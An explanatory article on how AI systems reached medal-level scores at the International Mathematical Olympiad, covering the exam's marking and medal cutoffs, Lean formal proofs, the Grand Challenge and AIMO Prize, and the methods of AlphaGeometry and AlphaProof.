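# How AI reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad: formal proof search in 2024, language models in 2025, and the bets on the result

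## The International Mathematical Olympiad as a test for machines

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly mathematics exam for students who have not started university. Romania hosted the first in 1959, with seven countries. More than 110 countries now send teams of up to six students. Contestants work alone on six problems and must write a complete proof for each.

AI researchers have treated the exam as a target since 2019. Two Google DeepMind systems together reached a silver-medal score in 2024, and language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold level in 2025. In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, each announced a perfect score, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). No machine has been an official contestant, and in 2026 the companies got the problems only after the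 students had finished. Some of these systems write proofs in a formal computer language, so a program can check every step. Others write ordinary mathematical prose, which a person or another model has to judge.

### The exam and how people mark it

Contestants get three problems and four and a half hours on each of two consecutive days. They may use pens, rulers and compasses, but not books, calculators or computers. The problems cover algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics (counting and arranging things). They require little prior knowledge, and even calculus is out of scope. Difficulty rises within each day. The International Mathematical Olympiad's *What is IMO?* gives the planned order, from easiest to hardest, as Problems 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6.

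Each solution earns a whole number of points from 0 to 7, so the highest possible total is 42. For each problem, the host country provides a team of markers, called coordinators, who write a marking scheme that sets how many points each kind of partial progress earns. The Jury, made up of the team leaders, approves the scheme. A contestant's leader and the coordinators then read the script separately and meet to agree on a score. If they can't agree, the dispute goes to the captain for that problem, then to the chief coordinator, and finally to the Jury.

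Evan Chen, an olympiad coach who coordinated in 2024 and 2025, recalls in his blog post *IMO 2024 and 2025* (vEnhance, 2025) that his team needed most of a day to draft the marking scheme for Problem 5 of 2024, before any of them had seen a student's paper. It helped that they had classified every possible optimal solution beforehand. Most papers then scored 0, 1 or 7. The schemes are internal, so outsiders have to grade a machine's proof without them.

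### Medals depend on the other contestants

Gold has no fixed score, because the Jury chooses the medal cutoffs once it knows the distribution of scores. Under the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Regulations* (2025), at most half of the contestants may receive medals unless two thirds of the Jury vote for more, and the numbers of gold, silver and bronze medals must be in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. Gold therefore goes to about one contestant in twelve. Myers (2026) explains in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* that since 2015 the Jury has voted on charts of medal numbers that leave out the scores, which makes it harder for leaders to pick the boundary that suits their own students.

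The cutoffs vary a lot from year to year. The figures below come from the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Results* for years up to 2025 and from Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) for 2026.

| Year | Contestants | Gold medals | Gold cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 619 | 52 | 24 |
| 2022 | 589 | 44 | 34 |
| 2023 | 618 | 54 | 32 |
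| 2024 | 609 | 58 | 29 |
| 2025 | 630 | 72 | 35 |
| 2026 | 666 | 55 | 29 |

A contestant who solves four problems completely and scores nothing on the other two gets 28 points. That score earned gold in 2021, bronze in 2022, and silver from 2023 to 2025. Ties can also affect the gold cutoff. A twelfth of the 2025 field would have been about 52 students, but Chen counts 45 who scored exactly 35 points. The Jury set the cutoff at 35 and awarded 72 gold medals, whereas a cutoff of 36 would have given 27.

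Medals are an odd way to measure a machine's performance. Epoch AI (2025), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, called them "a fickle metric" shortly before that year's exam. Different problems are hard for students and AI systems, but only the students' scores determine the medal cutoffs. A machine's medal therefore depends partly on whether it happens to be good at the problems that defeated the students.

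The *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (Chen, 2025) provides a second yardstick by rating the difficulty of every IMO problem from 2000 to 2024 in steps of five. A 5 is very easy by IMO standards, a 25 is a comfortable middle problem, and a 40 is too hard for the middle slot of either day. Only a handful of students solve a 45, and a 50 is "brutal". The scale continues to 60, for problems that no timed exam should contain. The 2024 problems were rated 5, 25 and 45 on the first day and 10, 35 and 40 on the second.

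Chen stresses that the ratings are his personal opinions, and he sometimes departs from the score statistics. Problem 3 of 2017 had an average score of 0.042 out of 7, against 2.304 for Problem 2 of the same day, yet he rates both 40. He explains that Problem 2 took up everyone's time and had an overly generous marking scheme. In *MOHS was a mistake*, a later post under the name vEnhance (2024), he complained that the scale had set off endless quarrels among students and told the stronger ones to stop using it. The ratings also assume a well-trained human student who knows a given list of theorems. They are still useful for describing an exam paper, but a problem rated 40 for students may not be equally hard for a program.

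### Answers, proofs and Lean

Problem 2 of 2022, which Chen rates 15, shows what the markers pay for. It asks for all functions f from the positive real numbers to the positive real numbers such that, for every x, there is exactly one y with

x·f(y) + y·f(x) ≤ 2.

The answer is f(x) = 1/x. A contestant might guess this quickly, but according to Epoch AI, a correct answer without a proof gets at most 1 point.

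The first half of the proof shows that f(x) = 1/x works. With this function, the condition becomes x/y + y/x ≤ 2. For positive x and y, that sum is at least 2 and equals 2 only when x = y, so for each x exactly one y satisfies the condition, namely x itself.

The second half of the proof rules out every other function. Call y a partner of x if the inequality holds for the pair. The inequality is symmetric, so x is also a partner of y. Suppose some x has a partner y different from itself. Since partners are unique, x is not its own partner, which means 2x·f(x) > 2, or f(x) > 1/x. In the same way, f(y) > 1/y. But then x·f(y) + y·f(x) is greater than x/y + y/x, which is at least 2, contradicting the assumption that x and y are partners. So every x is its own partner, and f(x) ≤ 1/x. If f(x) were strictly smaller than 1/x, a short calculation shows that y = 1/f(x) would be a second partner for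 x, which is impossible. Therefore f(x) = 1/x for every x.

Somebody who compared final answers would see none of this reasoning. To let a program check it, a mathematician can write the problem in Lean, a programming language and proof checker that Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft in 2013, according to Quanta Magazine's *At the Math Olympiad, Computers Prepare to Go for the Gold*. One way to state the problem is:

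```lean
theorem imo2022_p2 (f : ℝ → ℝ) (hf : ∀ x : ℝ, 0 < x → 0 < f x) :
    (∀ x : ℝ, 0 < x → ∃! y : ℝ, 0 < y ∧ x * f y + y * f x ≤ 2) ↔
    (∀ x : ℝ, 0 < x → f x = 1 / x) := by
  sorry
```

The label `hf` names the assumption that f takes positive values, `∃!` means "there is exactly one", and `↔` means that the two conditions are equivalent. `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A person or a machine has to replace it with steps that Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks proofs, will accept. Unless the kernel has a bug, every step it accepts follows from Lean's axioms and definitions, even if the proof is ugly.

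The guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may not match the problem on the exam paper. Even a small mistake in translation can make the proof worthless. Suppose a translator writes down just the harder half (a function with the property must be 1/x) and forgets to say, in the property, that x is positive. At x = 0 the inequality becomes y·f(0) ≤ 2. If a positive y satisfies that, so does y/2, so there is never exactly one. No function then has the property, and Lean will accept a proof a few lines long that doesn't solve the original problem.

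Problems that ask for an answer are also difficult to formalize. The statement above gives the answer away, but a prover that has to supply the set of solutions itself can supply "the set of all functions with this property", which is true and useless. The checker in *Compfiles*, a catalogue of competition problems in Lean, therefore prints the proposed answer for a human to judge, which for this problem is the function 1/x. The English originals need care too. *The formal-imo benchmark*, a Google collection of IMO statements in Lean, warns that the copies it drew on frequently contradict each other. When a machine does the translating, which researchers call autoformalization, it has to handle all of these difficulties itself.

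Formal proofs also take a lot of writing. For *A Lean Dataset for International Math Olympiad*, researchers wrote 5,880 lines of Lean to prove the IMO problems that still lacked public proofs in one standard test set, plus three other IMO problems. The best model they knew of could prove 2 of the 20 IMO problems in the test set, both from the 1950s or 60s.

### Why researchers expected machines to struggle

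The regulations require proposed problems to be new and unused in any other competition, and the shortlist stays secret until the following year's IMO. A system whose training ended before the exam therefore cannot have read the solutions. Researchers also did not expect old solutions to help much. Daniel Selsam of Microsoft Research told Quanta Magazine in 2020 that the detailed steps of past proofs are so specific that "there's nothing that works for the next problem."

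That claim was too strong, at least for techniques. Chen quotes the olympiad trainer Arthur Engel, who observed that an impossible problem becomes trivial for a student who has seen a related one in training, and a language model has been trained on nearly everything. But recognizing the related material is not always enough. Epoch AI points to a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad related to Gabriel graphs, an obscure topic. Several models identified the connection but still failed to solve the problem.

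The lack of an answer key matters because of how developers train these systems. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, each attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model can improve this way without being shown a solution, but only if the scores are reliable and easy to produce. A program can compare a numerical answer with the key, and Lean's kernel can check a Lean proof, but there is no such automatic check for a proof written in prose. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that the reinforcement learning behind language models' skill at mathematics relied heavily on short-answer problems, and that the same models were much weaker at proofs.

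The size of the search is another difficulty. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who won IMO gold in 1987, hoped that a computer might find the brilliant idea by trying thousands and rejecting the bad ones, as programs do in chess and Go. Selsam thought mathematics was harder than Go because a solver must find the right game before finding the best move in it.

Trying thousands of ideas uses inference compute, the computation a system does while solving a problem rather than during training. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of twenty. A hundred independent attempts then have about a 99.4% chance of including at least one correct proof. Lean's kernel can identify a correct formal proof, but a system that writes proofs in prose needs another way to tell which attempts are correct. Extra attempts don't help if the model has no chance of solving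 the problem. Epoch AI's writer ran OpenAI's o4-mini-high a hundred times on Problem 5 of 2024 and got no solution. Inference compute also makes the exam's time limit a weak constraint on machines, since a company can run thousands of processors during the same four and a half hours.

### The Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize

On 7 September 2019 de Moura (2019), in *IMO Grand Challenge*, posted a link on the Lean users' chat to a new project to build an AI that can win an IMO gold medal. Buzzard, who was on the team, wrote the same day that he had laughed when he first heard the idea that April. He had since come to think that a program might solve the occasional question, but he called gold "a very very lofty ambition". When Massot (2019), in *Team*, asked what the team was for, Selsam, one of the project's founders, answered that for the moment it was a list of people who liked the challenge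 and would help with rules and tools. Selsam hoped the challenge would become "the ImageNet of the 2020s", a phrase that Rute (2021), in *The Aim and Timeline IMO Grand Challenge*, later quoted to him. ImageNet was the image-recognition benchmark that had guided much of AI research in the previous decade.

Under the IMO Grand Challenge rules, which the organisers labelled a preliminary proposal, the machine receives each problem in Lean and must return a Lean proof. Lean's kernel must check the proof within 10 minutes, roughly the time a human judge spends on a script. There is no partial credit. The machine gets the same four and a half hours as the contestants for each set of three problems, with no other limit on computing power, but it may not use the internet. Its makers must release it as open source, in an easily reproducible form, before the first day of the exam. Later public bets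 on an AI gold medal were partly based on these rules.

Requiring formal proofs made the marking objective, and in 2019 hardly anyone expected a machine to write olympiad proofs in prose. When de Moura was asked in 2020 how Lean would do at that year's exam, he said "we'd probably get a zero". By January 2023 the project had stalled. Buzzard wrote in Lacker's thread *Current status?* (2020), which other users had revived, that as far as he knew the committee was inactive. Joseph Myers, who also wrote the analysis of medal boundaries, argued there for two further safeguards. He wanted entrants to declare themselves in advance, so that they could not publish only the good results, and independent people to agree on the formal statements before the contest. In the same discussion Selsam called the formal route "the underdog". He argued that it needed a great deal of human work that few people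 had a reason to do, while prose systems would improve as a side effect of larger language models.

In November 2023 the trading firm XTX Markets launched the next big prize, the $10 million Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad Prize (AIMO Prize), which calls for solutions in prose. It is independent of both the IMO and the Grand Challenge. The design principles in the AIMO Prize's *About the Prize* require a model to take the problems in the same form as human contestants and return solutions that an expert panel can read and grade by ordinary olympiad standards. The first model to perform at gold level in an AIMO-approved competition wins $5 million, provided its makers share it publicly. According to XTX Markets' *$10mn AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize Launches*, up to $5 million more is available for milestones along the way.

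The two sets of rules share only one requirement, openness, and the companies whose models reached gold level in July 2025 did not meet it because their models were proprietary. The models also wrote no Lean. In Thaman's thread *gdm claims gold medal* (2025), one user suggested that the Grand Challenge committee might relax its requirements for both openness and Lean, since the intent had surely been to require verifiable and reproducible methods. Buzzard disagreed, saying the intent had been "absolutely to demand the use of interactive theorem provers and open source methods."

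## How AlphaGeometry proves geometry theorems

AlphaGeometry was the first program to come close to gold-medal standard on part of the exam. Researchers at Google DeepMind and New York University presented it in January 2024 and released its code and model. It works only on plane geometry, which usually accounts for two of the six problems. It uses a small language taken from earlier geometry programs rather than Lean or ordinary prose. Statements in this language describe relations among points, such as three points lying on a line, four points lying on a circle, or two segments having equal length. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* that they did not use Lean because it still needed a lot of groundwork before it could express most IMO geometry problems.

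AlphaGeometry alternates between a symbolic engine and a language model. The engine follows fixed rules of logic and algebra to derive every consequence it can from the problem's assumptions. If those consequences include the theorem, the search ends. Otherwise the language model proposes an auxiliary construction, usually a point that the problem doesn't mention, and the engine runs again on the enlarged diagram. Because the engine supplies every step of the argument, a useless suggestion wastes time but can't make the proof wrong.

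### One theorem through the loop

Trinh and colleagues illustrate the loop with a theorem from school: if AB = AC in triangle ABC, the angles at B and C are equal. In the geometry language this takes one line. The assumptions come first, then a question mark, then the goal, `eqangle b a b c c b c a`. The goal means that the angle between BA and BC equals the angle between CB and CA. In the illustration, the engine's first run ends without reaching it. The language model then proposes D, the midpoint of BC, and the engine can finish:

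1. Since D is the midpoint, BD = DC, and B, D and C lie on a line.
2. Triangles ABD and ACD have matching sides (AB = AC, BD = DC, and AD belongs to both), so they are congruent and ∠ABD = ∠ACD.
3. Since D lies on BC, these are the angles ∠ABC and ∠ACB.

Olympiad problems can need several extra points. For Problem 3 of 2015, AlphaGeometry added three points and produced a 109-step proof (Trinh and Luong, 2024, *AlphaGeometry*). The program looks for useful points with a beam search, which keeps the 512 most promising sequences of constructions and tries 32 continuations of each, for up to 16 rounds.

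### Rules and algebra

The engine has two parts. The first, a deductive database, holds rules of the form "if P₁, …, Pₖ are true, then Q is true". For example, if A, B, P and Q lie on a circle, then angles APB and AQB are equal. The engine applies its rules to all the points in the diagram, adds the new facts to its list and repeats.

Rules like these are clumsy for the long sums of angles and ratios that fill olympiad proofs, so the second part does algebra. It gives each line AB a direction s(AB), the angle between the line and the horizontal, ignoring multiples of 180°. The statement ∠ABC = ∠XYZ then becomes

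s(AB) − s(BC) = s(XY) − s(YZ).

Taking logarithms makes equations between ratios linear too, so AB/CD = EF/GH becomes log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH. The engine can then solve all the equations together by Gaussian elimination, which adds and subtracts equations until the unknowns separate. Suppose the diagram yields a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d. The first equation gives a + c = 2b and the second gives a + c = 2d, so b = d. The engine checks the whole system systematically for such equalities.

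The rules and the algebra take turns. If a rule shows that AB is parallel to CD, the algebra gains the equation s(AB) = s(CD), and any equal angles that follow may let more rules apply. The process stops when neither part can add anything, usually after seconds and at most after a few minutes on ordinary processors. On the team's test of 30 IMO problems, the rules alone solved 7, and adding the algebra raised that to 14.

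This engine gives a somewhat weaker guarantee than Lean's small kernel because it relies partly on numerical coordinates, for instance to check that three points are not on a line. Trinh and Luong wrote that a computer had verified every solution, but Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, found a mistake in AlphaGeometry's published proof of Problem 1 from the 2020 IMO. The ninth step assumes that three points are collinear, which the proof never establishes. Duan, Liang and colleagues suspect a programming error, and they had an IMO gold medallist check their own system's proofs by hand.

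### Training data without human proofs

The language model had to learn which points are worth adding, but very few human geometry proofs existed in a form that a program could read, so the team generated its own proofs. A program first drew a random diagram by placing points one after another. The engine then derived everything it could about that diagram. For each derived fact, a traceback procedure found a minimal set of assumptions and deductions that led to it.

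The last step also shows which points were auxiliary. In a triangle ABC, the altitudes from B and C meet AC and AB at D and E and cross each other at H. The engine derives that AH is perpendicular to BC. The statement of this theorem doesn't need D and E, because H can be defined as the point where the perpendicular from B to AC meets the perpendicular from C to AB. But the proof uses D and E, since the right angles there put B, C, D and E on one circle and A, D, H and E on another. The program therefore moves the two points from the problem to the start of the proof, so the language model trains on a solution that begins by drawing points the problem doesn't mention.

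The team sampled nearly a billion sets of assumptions, using 100,000 processors for 72 hours. After removing duplicates, they had 100 million theorems with proofs, of which 9 million involved at least one auxiliary construction. They trained a small language model (151 million parameters) first on all the proofs and then only on those 9 million. Without the first stage, the number of test problems solved fell from 25 to 21, which suggests that a model proposes better points if it has also learned what the engine can do with them.

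None of the 30 test problems appeared in the synthetic data, but nearly 20 from a set of 231 mostly easier problems and famous theorems did. The method rediscovers textbook geometry by chance but rarely generates olympiad problems. Only about 0.05% of the synthetic proofs were longer than AlphaGeometry's average proof on the IMO test.

### The 30-problem test

The test set contains the 30 IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2022 that the language could express. It excludes geometric inequalities and combinatorial geometry, and covers 75% of the geometry problems that are not combinatorial. AlphaGeometry solved 25. For comparison, the team averaged human contestants' scores on the same problems, counting 4 points out of 7 as 0.57 of a problem. Gold medallists averaged 25.9, silver medallists 22.9, bronze medallists 19.3 and all contestants 15.2.

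"Near gold" therefore compares performance only on selected geometry problems that people had already translated, which is a narrower result than a medal. AlphaGeometry solved both geometry problems from each of the 2000 and 2015 olympiads, and the coach of the US team recommended full marks for its solutions. That would have given it 14 points in each year, enough for a bronze medal.

The translations could also make a problem easier. Trinh and colleagues present AlphaGeometry's solution to Problem 1 of 2004 as a more general theorem because its traceback found that one assumption was unnecessary. But the original problem asks for a proof that a certain point lies between B and C, and the solution proves only that it lies on the line BC, a gap that a coordinator could have questioned.

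### How much the language model contributed

In the original comparison, the language model looks decisive. The engine solved 14 problems alone, 15 with constructions from GPT-4, 18 with constructions from human-written heuristics, and 25 with constructions from AlphaGeometry's trained model. The heuristics ran on 250 parallel workers for an hour and a half to match AlphaGeometry's computing budget.

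Three months later, Wu's method narrowed the gap. The mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published this technique in 1978. It gives every point coordinates, turns the assumptions and the conclusion into polynomial equations, and eliminates variables to determine whether the conclusion follows. It needs no auxiliary points, but it does not produce a readable proof. Trinh and colleagues had reported that it solved 10 problems.

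Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, reran Wu's method and solved 15 problems, even though their software couldn't express 4 of the 30. Fourteen of those 15 took less than five seconds each on a laptop. They solved 21 by running Wu's method alongside AlphaGeometry's engine, with five minutes per problem. Wu's method alone had solved two problems that AlphaGeometry missed, so AlphaGeometry and Wu's method together solved 27, more than the average gold medallist.

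A combination with no learning thus solved only four fewer problems than AlphaGeometry. This is better evidence about the test than about the language model, though, because Wu's method doesn't involve choosing constructions. Duan and colleagues tested the language model's role more directly by replacing it with random choices. Their program adds random points to the diagram, runs a symbolic engine and tries again, up to 4,096 times. It solved 25 problems, the same number as AlphaGeometry. A second version, HAGeo, gives priority to points with a visible geometric coincidence, such as a place where three lines meet or a midpoint that lies on a circle. It solved 28 on a 64-core machine without a neural network.

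| Method | Solved of 30 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Wu's method, first test | 10 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Symbolic engine | 14 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Wu's method, second test | 15 | Sinha and colleagues |
| Engine with hand-written heuristics | 18 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Engine and Wu's method | 21 | Sinha and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 (24 without the faulty proof) | Trinh and colleagues; correction by Duan and colleagues |
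| New engine with random points | 25 | Duan and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry and Wu's method | 27 | Sinha and colleagues |
| New engine with HAGeo's heuristics | 28 | Duan and colleagues |

These comparisons don't show that the language model did nothing, because it and the random generator never used the same engine. The engine that Duan and colleagues built is about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's, and it can also recognize that two differently named points are the same. On a harder set of 409 problems, random points again beat AlphaGeometry, by 50% to 43%, but AlphaGeometry was running with its old engine and a much smaller beam than in the original test. The most likely explanation is that a trained model finds useful points in fewer attempts, and that on these 30 problems a fast engine can make the extra attempts in time.

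### What AlphaGeometry 2 changed

*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's second version, which improved nearly every component. The first change extended the geometry language, which can now express linear equations between lengths or angles, questions asking for the size of an angle, and problems about movement ("when X moves along this line, Z stays on a fixed circle"). The language also allows points that must satisfy three or more conditions at once. Intersecting two lines or circles can't produce such a point, so the program finds coordinates by numerical optimisation. The language now covers 88% of IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 66%.

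The new engine is over 300 times faster than the old one. On 25 IMO problems that need auxiliary points, the average running time fell from 1,180 seconds to 3.4. The old engine searched for similar triangles by trying combinations of points, and its worst-case running time grew with the eighth power of the number of points. The new one computes a label for the shape of each triple of points and looks for repeated labels.

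It can also handle two names for one point, which allows a common olympiad trick. Suppose lines a and b meet at X, and the task is to show that X lies on a circle. It may be easier to define X′ as a point where line a meets the circle, then prove that X′ lies on b. Two different lines can meet at only one point, so X and X′ are the same point, and X is on the circle.

The team also retrained the language models, using the architecture of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and about 300 million synthetic theorems. Half of the proofs contained auxiliary points, up from 9%. Before a model proposes a point, it now receives three kinds of information: what the engine has already proved, what else would follow if the goal were true, and what appears true when measured in the diagram. Several searches run in parallel with different models and settings, some going deep with few alternatives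 and others going wide. When a search fails, it adds any facts it has proved about the original diagram to a shared database that the other searches can use.

AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of 50 problems, or 84%. These came from the 45 IMO geometry problems set between 2000 and 2024, some of which were split in two when translated into AlphaGeometry's formal language. The first version solved 27, and the average gold medallist solved 40.9. Six of the eight unsolved problems still couldn't be expressed in the formal language. The other two, Problem 6 of 2018 and Problem 6 of 2023, require advanced techniques, such as inversion, that the engine lacks.

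The team used its success rate on past IMO problems as the main measure of progress and compared search settings on them, so the 84% is not a score on fresh problems. Some of the language models had also first trained on public mathematics datasets, although the synthetic theorems came from random diagrams rather than human-written problems. In a separate test, AlphaGeometry 2 solved 20 of 30 translated problems from the hard end of past IMO shortlists; none of these problems had appeared at an IMO.

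In these experiments, the engine alone solved 16 of the 50 problems. Adding a language model trained for only 250 steps raised that to 27, as many as the whole first system solved. Search was also essential. Of 26 problems that require auxiliary points, the models solved only 2 when they used just their single most likely suggestion, and 9 with 32 suggestions but no search tree.

Two other findings matter for the later contest between formal languages and prose. A model of the same size trained on an English translation of the data solved just as many problems, so the special notation wasn't helping. But the models couldn't write a complete proof without the engine, and OpenAI's o1, a general reasoning model, solved none of the 50 problems.

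### Problem 4 of 2024

The 2024 exam provided one new problem, Problem 4. It went to AlphaGeometry 2 because Lean's mathematical library had gaps in olympiad-style geometry, as Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. People translated the problem by hand. The program then solved it in 19 seconds, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

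The problem concerns a triangle ABC with AB < AC < BC and incenter I, the center of the circle that touches all three sides. X is the point on BC, other than C, for which the line through X parallel to AC touches this incircle. Y is the point on BC, other than B, for which the line through Y parallel to AB touches it. The line AI meets the circle through A, B and C again at P, while K and L are the midpoints of AC and AB. Contestants had to prove that

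∠KIL + ∠YPX = 180°.

Midpoints and incenters rarely have a simple relation to each other, so Chervonyi and colleagues expected a human contestant to use trigonometry or complex numbers. AlphaGeometry 2 instead added one point, E, on the line BI with ∠AEB = 90°.

E connects the two halves of the diagram through two pairs of similar triangles. Triangle ABE has a right angle at E, and its angle at B is half of ∠ABC. Triangle YBI has the same angle at B and, because of the tangent through Y, a right angle at I, so the two triangles are similar. L is the midpoint of AB, the longest side of right triangle ABE, so LA = LE. P is also equally far from I and C, and ∠ALE and ∠IPC both equal ∠ABC, so triangles ALE and IPC are similar.

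From the side ratios in these triangles, the engine can show that AKI is similar to BPY and ALI is similar to CPX. This gives ∠AIK = ∠BYP and ∠AIL = ∠CXP, so ∠BYP and ∠CXP add up to ∠KIL. Because the points lie in the order B, X, Y, C, these are also two of the angles of triangle PXY. The third angle is ∠YPX, so ∠KIL + ∠YPX = 180°, which completes the proof.

Joseph Myers, who chaired the problem selection committee, gave the solution all 7 points, a quarter of the 28 that Google DeepMind's two systems earned that year. The solution was elegant, but Problem 4 was fairly easy. Chen rates it 10 on his difficulty scale, and Duan and colleagues' program, which has no language model, also solved it within 20 seconds.

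### Why the method stops at geometry

In Trinh and Luong's announcement, Ngô Bảo Châu, a Fields medallist and IMO gold medallist, compared olympiad geometry to chess because both have few sensible moves at each step. Selsam's worry about having to find the right game first applies less to geometry, because the developers could choose one game and use it for every problem.

Trinh and colleagues list four things their method would need to work in another field: a formal implementation of the field's objects and definitions, a generator of random assumptions, a symbolic engine, and a traceback procedure for that engine. Combinatorics had little of this. In Problem 5 of 2024, contestants had to find how many attempts a snail needs to be sure of crossing a board of 2024 rows and 2023 columns with monsters hidden on it. A formal language for this problem must describe boards, moves, hidden information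 and strategies, and the next combinatorics problem may need none of them. It's also unclear how to generate useful training examples, because a randomly invented game may have no interesting theorem, whereas randomly placed points nearly always give a diagram with some provable facts.

An engine for combinatorics would also be harder to build. A geometry problem in AlphaGeometry's language has a fixed number of points, so the engine can keep deriving facts until there are no new ones. Combinatorics problems often require a proof for every whole number n, which no list of facts about individual cases can provide. Even AlphaGeometry 2 can't express geometry problems with n points. Combinatorics also has no procedure comparable to Wu's method, which showed decades before AlphaGeometry that a program could in principle decide any plane geometry statement made of equations.

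Lean can express such problems, and experts translated both 2024 combinatorics problems into it for AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's other system. Hubert and colleagues report that AlphaProof solved neither.

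## How AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean

Algebra, number theory and combinatorics have no engine like AlphaGeometry's, so Google DeepMind's AlphaProof has to choose every step of a proof itself, and Lean only checks that each step is valid. AlphaProof combines a language model with the methods of AlphaZero, the company's earlier program, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Google DeepMind announced the exam result in July 2024. Hubert and colleagues published the method in *Nature* in November 2025.

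### Proving as a game

People usually write Lean proofs as a series of commands called tactics. After each tactic, Lean displays the remaining goals and the facts available for proving them. AlphaProof treats the remaining goals as the position in a game and each tactic as a move. Lean rejects illegal moves immediately, and the game ends when no goals remain. Unlike in chess, no opponent can end the game by winning it, so a prover that takes a wrong turn can keep making legal moves forever.

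The game can be very short. Problem 2 of 2020 gives real numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 that add up to 1, and asks for a proof that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃ · bᵇ · cᶜ · dᵈ < 1.

Hubert and colleagues print a proof by AlphaProof that has just two steps. The first applies a theorem from Lean's library, the weighted inequality between geometric and arithmetic means. With a, b, c and d as both the numbers and their weights, the theorem gives aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ ≤ a² + b² + c² + d². It is then enough to prove that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)(a² + b² + c² + d²) is less than 1. The second step does this with `nlinarith`, a tactic that multiplies known inequalities together and looks for a combination that yields the goal. This replaces a calculation that a student would have to write out in full, though AlphaProof also supplies hints about the cubes of a − b, b − c, c − d and 1 − a.

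### What the network predicts

A neural network with 3 billion parameters generates the moves. It takes the current position as text and outputs a policy, which proposes tactics six at a time, and a value, which estimates how many more tactics the proof will need.

AlphaZero's value predicted who would win a game, but proofs have no winner or loser, so AlphaProof's developers based its value on proof length instead. According to *DeepMind’s latest*, a news article based partly on an interview with Thomas Hubert, they rewarded the network for each statement it proved or disproved and penalized it for each step. If the penalty is one point per tactic, a position ten tactics from the end of a proof has a value of −10.

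The survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes two stages of training before the network attempted its first proof. The developers first trained it on 300 billion tokens (fragments of text), then on 300,000 pairs of a position in a proof and the tactic that came next. The pairs came from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. After this training, the network could imitate Mathlib's proofs, which are mostly general theory rather than olympiad solutions.

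### How the search picks a move

AlphaProof builds a tree of positions by Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaZero used, because one bad choice could ruin the whole proof if it always played the tactic the network rated highest. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (Cosler, Cremers and colleagues, 2026), which applies the same approach to security protocols, divides each round of the search into four phases. The program first moves down the tree from the starting position, choosing a tactic at each step. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new position. The network then estimates that position's value, and the program uses the estimate to update every position on the path back to the start.

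Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, present an open prover modelled on AlphaProof and write out the rule for choosing a tactic. With the constants that Hubert and colleagues list for AlphaProof, the program picks the tactic a with the highest score

0.99^L(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)).

Here L(a) is the estimated number of steps left after playing a, P(a) is the weight the policy gives a, N is the number of visits to the current position, and n(a) is the number of times the search has tried a. The factor c, which equals 0.001 + ln((N + 3201)/3200), grows slowly with N. The first term favours tactics that seem to bring the end of the proof closer, and the second favours tactics that the search has tried less often.

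Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times and is choosing between two tactics with equal weight. It has tried A 95 times and expects 20 more steps after it. It has tried B only 5 times and expects 22 more steps after it. A scores about 0.820 and B about 0.828, so the search tries B, even though it expects fewer steps after A. If B's estimate stays the same for four more visits, A takes the lead again.

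The policy's probabilities have little influence on P(a) because AlphaProof flattens them with a temperature of 200. In the version by Wang and colleagues, this amounts to taking the 200th root of each probability, so a tactic rated a thousand times more probable than another gets only about 3.5% more weight. The policy influences the search mainly through which tactics it proposes.

Six proposals may not include the right tactic when it contains a particular algebraic expression. AlphaProof therefore samples more tactics at positions that the search keeps revisiting, a technique called progressive sampling. A position gets another batch if the number of batches so far is at most 0.01 · N^0.6, where N is the number of visits to that position. The second batch comes after about 2,150 visits and the third after about 6,800, so most positions never get a second.

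It's hard to tell how much this machinery contributes to AlphaProof's strength, but Wang and colleagues' open imitation provides some evidence. With 512 rounds per search and 32 attempts per problem, their prover solved 188 of the 244 competition problems in miniF2F, a standard Lean test set that is mostly easier than the IMO. Sixteen times as many rounds brought the total to 195. When they set every value estimate to zero, the prover still solved 193, although its proofs became slightly longer. On this test, then, a trained policy with a modest search was enough to solve nearly all the problems the prover could solve. But their network is about half the size of AlphaProof's, and search might help more on harder problems.

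### When one goal becomes several

Many tactics split a goal into several. For example, the Lean statement of Problem 2 from 2022 is an equivalence between two conditions, and the tactic `constructor` replaces it with two goals, one for each direction. The search needs only one working tactic to solve the original goal, but `constructor` works only if the search proves both new goals.

*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) had already adapted AlphaZero-style search to such branching proofs. Each round of its search selected a whole partial proof, with all the subgoals that the tactics created. In the design of Wang and colleagues, each round follows a single path, so it must choose one subgoal to work on, favoring the hardest.

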